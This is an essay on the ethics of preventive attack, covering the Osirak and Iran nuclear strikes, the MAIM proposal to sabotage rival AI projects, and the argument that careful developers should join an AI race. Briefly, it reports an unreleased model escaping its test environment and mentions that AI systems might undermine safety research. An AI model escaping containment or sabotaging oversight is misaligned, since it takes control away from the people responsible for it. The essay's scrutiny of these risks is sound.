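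Preparation can make people liable to attack only if what they are preparing is wrong. If Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear bomb to destroy Tel Aviv, the scientists who knowingly helped him were contributing to an unjust threat. It is less clear that they had done anything to lose their protection from attack if he wanted it only to deter Israel from using its own. A government considering a preventive attack therefore needs evidence of what its rival intends to do with the weapon as well as evidence that the rival is building it, and evidence of intentions is usually much weaker than evidence of physical facilities.

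### If every state could strike first

The American philosopher David Luban argued in *Preventive War* (2004) that a rule allowing preventive attacks might do more harm than good, even if one such attack would be beneficial on balance. A rule has to apply to everyone, and many states have a hostile neighbour that is growing stronger. If each of them may attack before the neighbour becomes dangerous, war will be an ordinary instrument of policy rather than a last resort. The neighbour, knowing the rule, also has a reason to strike first, which makes the security dilemma worse.

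Governments would also make mistakes. If they acted only on intelligence that was right three times out of four, then in twenty preventive attacks they would attack about five countries that posed no threat. The United States and Britain justified invading Iraq in 2003 by saying it had weapons of mass destruction, but reports the next year found that their intelligence services had used unreliable information, as The New Arab recalls in *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. A state that waits until an attack is imminent can at least see direct evidence of the threat, such as troops massing at the border.

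Luban would still allow a preventive attack against what he calls a rogue state, meaning one with a militaristic government, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do serious harm. Only the likely victim could carry out the attack. Iraq in 1981 fits the description fairly well, since it had invaded Iran the previous September, and Israel had some reason to think itself a likely target. But each government would decide for itself which states were rogue, and most would conclude that their own enemies qualified.

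### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and on 22 June the United States joined in by attacking three of them. Israel said that Iran was close to having a bomb and intended to destroy Israel. Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful.

Iran had given other countries more cause for concern than Iraq had in 1981. The day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations by failing for years to explain undeclared nuclear material. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. But American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that they did not think Iran was building a weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June. Iran was closer than Iraq to satisfying Walzer's second condition, but it's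 hard to see why Israel could not have waited at least until the negotiators met.

The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 dead in the twelve-day war, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, some of them at home. On McMahan's account, a scientist's liability depends on whether he was knowingly helping to prepare an unjust attack. His family and neighbours were not liable.

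The Security Council did not condemn anyone that month, and the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the agency's board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the principles of the UN Charter, according to the Persian text of his November 2026 report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026).

People still disagree about what the strikes achieved. President Trump said that they had "obliterated" the programme, and his vice president, JD Vance, later insisted that Iran had lost its ability to enrich uranium (Iran Herald, *JD Vance dismisses Iran's peace talks denial*). But in February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, again saying that they were preventing it from building a nuclear weapon. If the first strikes had removed the danger, the two countries should not have needed a second war eight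 months later. That war has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab. A few weeks into it, Grossi said in an interview that much of the programme had survived, including the knowledge and the industrial capacity (Dawn, *IAEA director stresses need to return to Iran nuclear negotiations*).

The strikes also left other governments knowing less about the programme. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost every day. By November 2026 it could not say where the highly enriched uranium was or what state it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi had said in July that the uranium was probably still at the bombed sites, but that inspectors would have to return to be certain, according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran's enriched uranium likely still at nuclear sites* (2026). Inspectors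 have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They were about to visit it when Israel attacked.

None of this proves that Iran has begun to build a bomb. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its other enrichment plants, which must have slowed any attempt. Historians may not be able to tell for years whether the war changed the Iranian government's mind, and in which direction, since Braut-Hegghammer needed three decades and new Iraqi sources to reach her conclusion about Osirak.

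Diplomacy has not resolved the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. A memorandum in June 2026 called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions*, 2026). On 12 November Trump suggested there was no need for a deal (The Business Times), but two weeks later he said he was giving Iran every chance to make one (CBS News, *Iran War Updates*). Iran has refused to discuss its nuclear programme until the war and an American naval blockade end (India TV News, *Trump rules out deal with Iran*).

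### Denying others the weapon one already has

Most experts believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, although it has never admitted having them. The United States has thousands and is the only country to have used them in war. Critics ask what entitles either country to bomb another for trying to get them. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, accuses Israel of trying to preserve its nuclear monopoly by force and thinks this may encourage the nuclear proliferation that Israel fears.

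Iraq and Iran had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons and Israel had not, but breaking a treaty does not by itself make a country's scientists and soldiers liable to attack. The treaty also leaves enforcement to the IAEA and the Security Council, and in 1981 the IAEA had said that Iraq was keeping its promise. The United States has promised under the same treaty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

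Defenders of the strikes may argue that it matters who has the weapon, which is similar to the worse-actor argument. Israel might keep a bomb for decades and never use it, whereas Saddam Hussein later used chemical weapons against Iranian soldiers and Iraqi Kurds. If there is good evidence of such a difference, it is consistent to treat the two governments differently. But a state is a poor judge of its own trustworthiness, and Iranians can point out that Israel and the United States have twice attacked them.

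Another defence of such attacks is that every additional nuclear power increases the risk of war, theft or accident, however well that country behaves. This defence doesn't require believing that Israel is better than Iran. But it would also be a reason for Israel and the United States to give up their own weapons, so a government that relies on it should be willing to accept limits on itself. Israel has never accepted the inspections that the Security Council called for in 1981.

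A hypocrite can still be right to prevent a harm. A burglar may stop a murder, for example, even though he breaks the law himself. So inconsistency alone does not make a preventive strike wrong. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the people under attack are liable to attack. If Israel may keep a bomb to deter its enemies, it is hard to explain why Iranians would do wrong by building one for the same reason, so the attacker has to show that they want it for something worse.

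### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some writers now propose using the threat of preventive attack to restrain the development of artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. If one state came close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, it might be able to dominate every other state, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would try to stop that state before either could happen.

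Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each state would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed likely to upset the balance of power. A state might begin by secretly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces an AI system, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. If every government expected sabotage to make its project fail, none would gain much by starting one. MAIM is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and design their own successors.

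Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But under MAIM a state would act before its rival succeeded, not in retaliation, so carrying out the threat would still have a purpose. MAIM therefore avoids Kavka's paradox about intending to do something useless and wrong. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

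Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The last stage might also be too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis points out that this is circular, since a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold worries that a state might miss a real advance, or attack a harmless project because it had misread the evidence, as the United States and Britain did in Iraq.

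Abecassis also thinks that sabotage would only cause delays. Developers can restore a damaged system from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued. A delay is a weak deterrent to a government that thinks it is competing for permanent dominance. To deter such a government, a rival would have to threaten targets outside the AI project, which could lead to a wider war.

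Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that stops its project because of the threat loses roughly what it would lose if its rivals attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope. This is convincing if the attackers would destroy only the project, but weaker if they might go further or if the state could use its computers for something less threatening.

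*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to protect their systems from hackers and saboteurs, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that standoff would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like a drastic escalation. But a company has to protect its systems from thieves and terrorists, and it may be impossible to keep them out while letting a foreign government in.

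In their reply to the critics, Hendrycks and Khoja made the proposal less dependent on a single clear line. They argue that deliberate ambiguity, continuing talks and small early acts of sabotage can all warn a rival. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also say that even if MAIM does not stop a determined government, it can slow the project and push its developers towards safer methods. In this version, MAIM is meant to last only some years, while states develop ways of checking on one another. This aim is more realistic than preventing superintelligence altogether, but less ambitious.

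Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive, so a state that sabotages it is defending itself. Whether they are right depends on the rival's aims. On McMahan's account, engineers who knowingly help their government gain power over every other country might be liable to some interference. Most AI researchers have no such aim, though some may be creating a serious danger without meaning to. The method of attack also matters, since spoiling a training run need not hurt anyone and is much easier to justify than bombing a building full of technicians.

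MAIM is less open to the charge of inconsistency than Israel or the United States, because every state would accept for itself the limit that it imposed on others. But it would also give every state permission to act against its rivals, which is what Luban warned against. Each large data centre would be a possible target for any government that thought its owner was getting too far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best systems.

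Other writers want to make an attack seem less necessary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could reduce the risk of preventive war by convincing its adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to trample them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls for both sides to combine restraint with resilience, so that each has less to fear from the other's progress. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (2026) also relies on resilience, and proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt. That proposal conflicts directly with MAIM, which works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

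Hendrycks and Khoja think that states would accept inspections of their data centres to avoid sabotage. A threat may persuade a state to accept inspections if the threatened state believes that cooperating will keep it safe. Iran no longer seems to believe this. In November 2026, it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

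## Building advanced AI because others will

Several companies are trying to build AI systems far more capable than people, and some of the people doing the work think such systems could destroy humanity. They often defend the work by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful developers to lead. This is a worse-actor argument, but it differs from George's case, which was so hard because there was only one job to fill. Several companies can build AI at once, so a careful company that joins them may only add one more dangerous project.

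### The developers' argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a recent version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the danger of building AI depends on how developers train and test their systems and whether they hold one back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Since many organisations can build powerful AI, he thinks a careful company could make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company.

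Amodei hopes to achieve this through a "Race to the Top", not simply by finishing first. In such a race, rivals copy Anthropic's safety methods and compete for staff who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and he writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, Anthropic mainly reduces the harm its rivals do, whereas George would have kept his rival out of the laboratory.

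But Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is an argument about who wins. He admits that the two aims conflict, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad idea if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. He also points out that a company in second place can still have some of this influence, as Amodei concedes. So the case for leading depends on how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind, and how much less it would provoke its rivals.

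OpenAI relies more on the benefits of AI. In an essay summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter systems, citing gains in science, medicine, business and cyber defence. Those benefits would be a reason to build AI even if OpenAI had no rivals. But a company that relies on them has to show that they outweigh the whole risk, while a company that relies on the worse-actor argument only has to show that its involvement reduces the risk.

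### When joining a race reduces the risk

Suppose a careless developer, working alone, would create a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. A careful developer then joins, and the two are equally likely to finish first. Because they are competing, the careless developer takes more risks than it would have alone, and the careful one takes more than it would like.

| | Risk if the careful developer wins | Risk if the careless developer wins | Total risk |
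|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer stays out | – | 25% | 25% |
| Careful developer joins a mild race | 14% | 30% | 22% |
| Careful developer joins a fierce race | 20% | 32% | 26% |

The total is the average of the two risks, since each developer wins half the time. Joining the mild race lowers the risk by 3 points, and joining the fierce race raises it by 1. In the fierce race the careful developer is still much safer than its rival, and safer than the rival would have been alone, but joining raises the total risk because half the time it loses to a rival that it has made more reckless.

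A careful developer with a better chance of winning would do more good. If f is its chance of finishing first, joining the mild race helps when

14f + 30(1 − f) < 25,

that is, when f is above about 31 per cent. In the fierce race, f has to be above about 58 per cent. The developer therefore has a reason to work faster, but working faster may increase its own risk and its rival's, so the 14 and the 30 may not stay where they are.

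The argument could still work if the careful developer influenced the careless one. If the careless developer copied enough of the careful one's safety methods to lower its risk in the fierce race from 32 per cent to 26, the total risk would fall to 23 per cent. Amodei hopes for this effect, but it has to be larger than the effect of the added competition.

The comparison also assumes that somebody else would certainly have built the system. If the chance of that was only 80 per cent, staying out carries a risk of 0.8 × 25, or 20 per cent. If the careful developer's entry makes a race certain, joining raises the risk in both cases, to 22 or 26 per cent. The argument of people who say that AI is inevitable therefore depends on that claim, and their own work helps to make it true.

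Assuming that the careful developer's entry does not affect the careless developer's decision to build, whether joining the mild race lowers the risk depends largely on whether the careful developer would stop if no rival appeared. If it would stop, joining carries a risk of 0.8 × 22, or 17.6 per cent, which is better than staying out. If it would carry on alone at a risk of 14 per cent, the total is (0.8 × 22) + (0.2 × 14), or 20.4 per cent, which is slightly worse than staying out.

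A moderate deontologist would require more than a net reduction in risk. In the mild race, joining lowers the total risk from 25 points to 22, with the careful developer responsible for 7 of those points and its rival for 15. If harm that an agent causes counts twice as much as harm it fails to prevent, joining scores 29 (2 × 7 + 15) and staying out scores 25, so the careful developer should stay out.

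### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of Claude, its AI system. He explains the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he is frank about the case against it. He thinks advanced AI has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that there is a serious chance Anthropic will play an important part in the disaster.

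Carlsmith does not believe anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, and doing so left him more pessimistic. In his summary, developers must either get lucky or get AI systems to solve the problem for them. These systems would have to make huge scientific progress very quickly, even though people would struggle to check their work and some of the systems might be trying to undermine it.

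He also does not think that medical and economic benefits currently justify the danger, and he suggests that even selfish people would probably do better to wait at least a few years. He concludes that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence "appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead." He adds that some of these justifications are bad, such as that of someone who says others will build it and wants to be part of the action. The physicist Burke, who worked on the atomic bomb to advance his career, would be an example.

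Carlsmith joined Anthropic partly because frontier developers can do some useful things better than others can, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the most capable systems and giving governments credible evidence of it. He thinks this probably outweighs Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and many of them might be working on safety elsewhere.

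Carlsmith also thinks it could be right to work at the company even if it does more harm than good. An employee usually strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, but someone whose own work pushes in a better direction can be an exception. This makes his position easier to defend than George's, because George would have made weapons, only more slowly than his replacement, whereas Carlsmith was hired to influence how the system behaves. However, a well-behaved system is also a better product, and a respected critic who joins a company makes it look more trustworthy. Carlsmith recognises the second problem and says he published his doubts partly to show how limited his endorsement was. Wisor would call this expressive responsibility.

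### His treatment of deontology and the prisoner's dilemma

In a footnote on deontology, Carlsmith accepts that working for a harmful organisation might have good results and still be impermissible. He does not try to settle the matter, but reports a "reasonably strong intuition" that at least some safety researchers at AI companies are acting both beneficially and permissibly.

That intuition seems right about a researcher who looks for signs of deception in an AI system, since it is hard to see whom she wrongs by looking. It is a much weaker guide to the case of the people who train more powerful systems, or the executives who decide to train them. Carlsmith's essay is therefore a better defence of his own job than of Anthropic's main activity. He comes close to accepting this when he writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to try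 to build superintelligence with current knowledge.

Some decision theorists think that a person should choose as if she were choosing for everyone who reasons in the same way. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, this suggests that Anthropic should stop, because that is the policy it wants every developer to follow. Carlsmith answers in another footnote that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning Anthropic uses, so Anthropic cannot treat its own choice as a choice for them.

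This shows that Anthropic could not stop the race by reasoning well, but its choice may still be linked to some other companies' choices, even if not to everyone's. Leaders at several companies say they would like the industry to go more slowly. If their choices are linked, they would have to ask what would happen if they all stopped together, which might be much better than if only one did.

### What readers objected to

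One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, thought Carlsmith had fully justified not working at Anthropic and then drawn the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. The first reader also objected that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the AI companies, and that he might have done more good by lobbying for an international treaty to restrain all of them.

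Carlsmith supports worldwide restraint, but he thinks a pause mostly buys time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also thinks people inside companies can promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger. But he declined to explain how he compared the job with his other options. That comparison matters because the worse-actor argument shows at most that joining is better than doing nothing.

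Another reader asked what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out of the race. Carlsmith had written that dropping out might someday be right, and that he wished he were more confident the company would then do it. Others wondered whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried to pull out. One of them understood that a special trust controlled three of the five seats on Anthropic's board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement. The company has since gained many more shareholders. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

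Carlsmith will have a financial interest too, since Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. He acknowledges that this could bias him and plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos had no financial stake in the atomic bomb, but most of them still found it hard to stop working on it.

### Imposing a risk without consent

Carlsmith objects to any private company having the power to put everyone alive in such danger. Other critics think this is enough to make the work wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared AI companies to people playing Russian roulette with everyone else's lives without their permission. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be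 safe.

The critics' objection is better understood as a claim about the size of a risk and who controls it than as an objection to every risk, however small. A driver puts a few people at a small risk under rules they can help to change, and most of them benefit from being able to drive themselves. An AI company that accepts a 14 per cent risk of catastrophe risks the lives of people in every country, most of whom have no influence over the company.

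A careful developer could answer that its work makes everyone safer. In the mild race above, the developer's entry reduces each person's risk from 25 per cent to 22, so everyone has a reason to welcome it, much as each of the captives had a reason to want Jim to shoot. But this shows only that people would prefer a race with the careful developer to one without it, and they might prefer no race at all. The developer cannot claim their agreement if it also helps to keep the race going, for example by opposing laws that would slow everyone down.

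The reply also depends on whether the race is fierce. Joining a fierce race makes everyone slightly worse off, and the public cannot tell whether this one is fierce, because the companies hold most of the evidence. This seems to me the strongest part of the objection.

Someone can think consent is sometimes unnecessary and still object to a company being the only judge of whether its own work makes people safer. A government could judge instead, though it could represent only its own citizens.

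### Do the other developers want to race?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025, thinks that people who condemn working at AI companies misunderstand the race. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that they imagine everyone wants to go slowly but goes fast to keep up. He agreed that if this were so, racing would be wrong in the way that littering is. But he thinks too many developers do not believe in the danger or do not care about it, and would not slow down even if the others did.

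Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic left the race, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting ambitious staff. He also expected that if everyone in the world who shares his worries kept away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly, and he thought the result would be bad on balance. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in the company. That is a reason to look for independent evidence of what rivals would do, though it doesn't refute his argument.

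*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model of an AI race. It assumes that all the competitors understand the danger. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. If the winner's safety is s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

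Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the second team's safety is s, the leader can choose a safety level of almost s + d and still win. The second team will cut its safety further as long as it would rather win at s than let the leader win at s + d, that is, as long as

s > (1 − e)(s + d).

It stops cutting safety when s equals (1 − e)d/e, and the leader's safety is then d/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.2, that chance falls to 50 per cent. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

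Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger also grows as teams learn more about one another's skill. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to skip safety precautions.

Karnofsky's rivals do not fit this model, because they do not believe in the danger. We can add such a rival by supposing that the second team always chooses zero safety. The leader's safety then falls from d/e to d, which is 0.1 in the example, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent. But if the leader gives up, disaster is certain. So a reckless rival makes the race more dangerous and gives the leader a stronger reason to stay in it.

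*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. It argues that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power should also expect a race for it to risk a great-power war and loss of control over the AI. Two governments that understood this would each prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, so they would face an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky could accept this reasoning and reply that many actual competitors do not understand the danger.

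Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the problem differently than Karnofsky does. It says that a "collective action problem" led the company to change its safety commitments. Both descriptions could be partly true if some developers would slow down when others did and some would not. Voluntary agreement might then work for the first group, but only a law could restrain the others.

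### Promises that depend on rivals

In its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own systems to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

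Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" systems, roughly those that could double the speed of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a system, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
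- There is strong evidence that all competitors with such systems can make that argument about their own. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when the worse-actor argument matters most, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether one is. Anthropic may then go ahead on the ground that its own systems add little to a danger that others have already created. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the company must compare its systems with its rivals', report what it has done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and the trust.

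OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". The company would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to find that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. OpenAI later said that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

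| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals change what the company must do | It lacks clear evidence of a lead, and strong evidence that all close rivals are safe | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| What the company may then do | Go ahead without showing that catastrophic risk is contained | Adjust its own safety requirements |
| Conditions | Publish its reasoning, with approval from the board and trust if comparison with rivals plays a major role | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, find no meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective |

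OpenAI's clause has the better trigger because it requires evidence that a rival has acted. If OpenAI is unsure, its requirements stay as they are, whereas under Anthropic's policy, uncertainty about rivals releases the company from its promise to delay. But Anthropic requires approval from people other than the executives who want to go ahead. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is vaguer than either, since it says only that the company's adoption of its safety measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

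All three companies would fail a strict version of the expected-harm test, because a company can satisfy these clauses without showing that going ahead lowers the total risk. OpenAI comes closest to passing, but several developers could each add less than a "meaningful" amount of risk and still raise the total.

The worse-actor argument also implies that a company should stop competing when a more careful developer is about to win. OpenAI accepted this in its 2018 charter, which promised that it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A company that relies on the argument without accepting this consequence is assuming that it will always be more careful than its competitors.

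People disagree about how much Anthropic changed its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, says that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. The employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy was easy to read as a promise to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Earlier versions had allowed for revision if others did not follow. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader objected that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly. The objection seems fair, because a promise to pause reassures people mainly when keeping it would require a sacrifice, and the sacrifice is greatest when rivals go ahead.

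Anthropic has since softened the change slightly. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its promises do not cover. Outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to a promise to consider pausing, although they can observe whether it pauses.

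### What happened when companies held back

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its closed test environment. OpenAI still launched a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, within weeks. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman then told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. Later in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

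Amodei published his first essay on slowing down the same month. He proposed that companies embed independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and that governments and industry work together to control the pace of development. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei notes that an accord between the White House and AI companies later recommended similar steps for the industry. This fits his theory that good practices spread, although the accord might have recommended these steps without Anthropic's commitment.

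On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also put off the general release of some advanced models. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, was moving more than 100 others, and might extend the delay. Smaller research projects continued, and UA.News says they will make up for part of the lost time.

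OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later. The company proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new level of capability. It cited the September pause as an example of its own restraint.

These events count against the claim that no company can hold back alone. Two of the leading developers did so within four months, and neither waited for the other to promise the same. The events are much weaker evidence about how rivals respond. Anthropic's delay came two months after OpenAI's September pause, but there is no evidence that one led to the other. Karnofsky was also predicting what would happen if a company left the race, and rivals have much less reason to welcome a company's absence if it returns after six weeks.

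The companies also seem willing to do less alone than they want the law to require of everyone. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, but Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, according to Business Today. Perhaps 14 days is the longest it can wait without falling too far behind rivals that don't wait at all. If so, the gap between the two figures roughly shows how much competition reduces caution, and it is a good reason for the law Amodei wants.

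Both companies also say they would give up under some conditions. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. OpenAI says it would rather have no superintelligence than one that took control of the future away from people. These statements would be worth more if the companies said in advance what evidence would make them stop, because people absorbed in a project may not notice when their reason for it has gone, as the Manhattan Project scientists found. Anthropic might do so in a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which it plans to publish by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

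A company that wants to respond to its rivals' behaviour also has to know what they are doing. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI now plans to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company treats as a rough guide to a model's intelligence. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, this kind of openness increases the danger because each team learns how close the others are. Rivals would also need to see one another's safeguards for the information to give them a reason to slow down.
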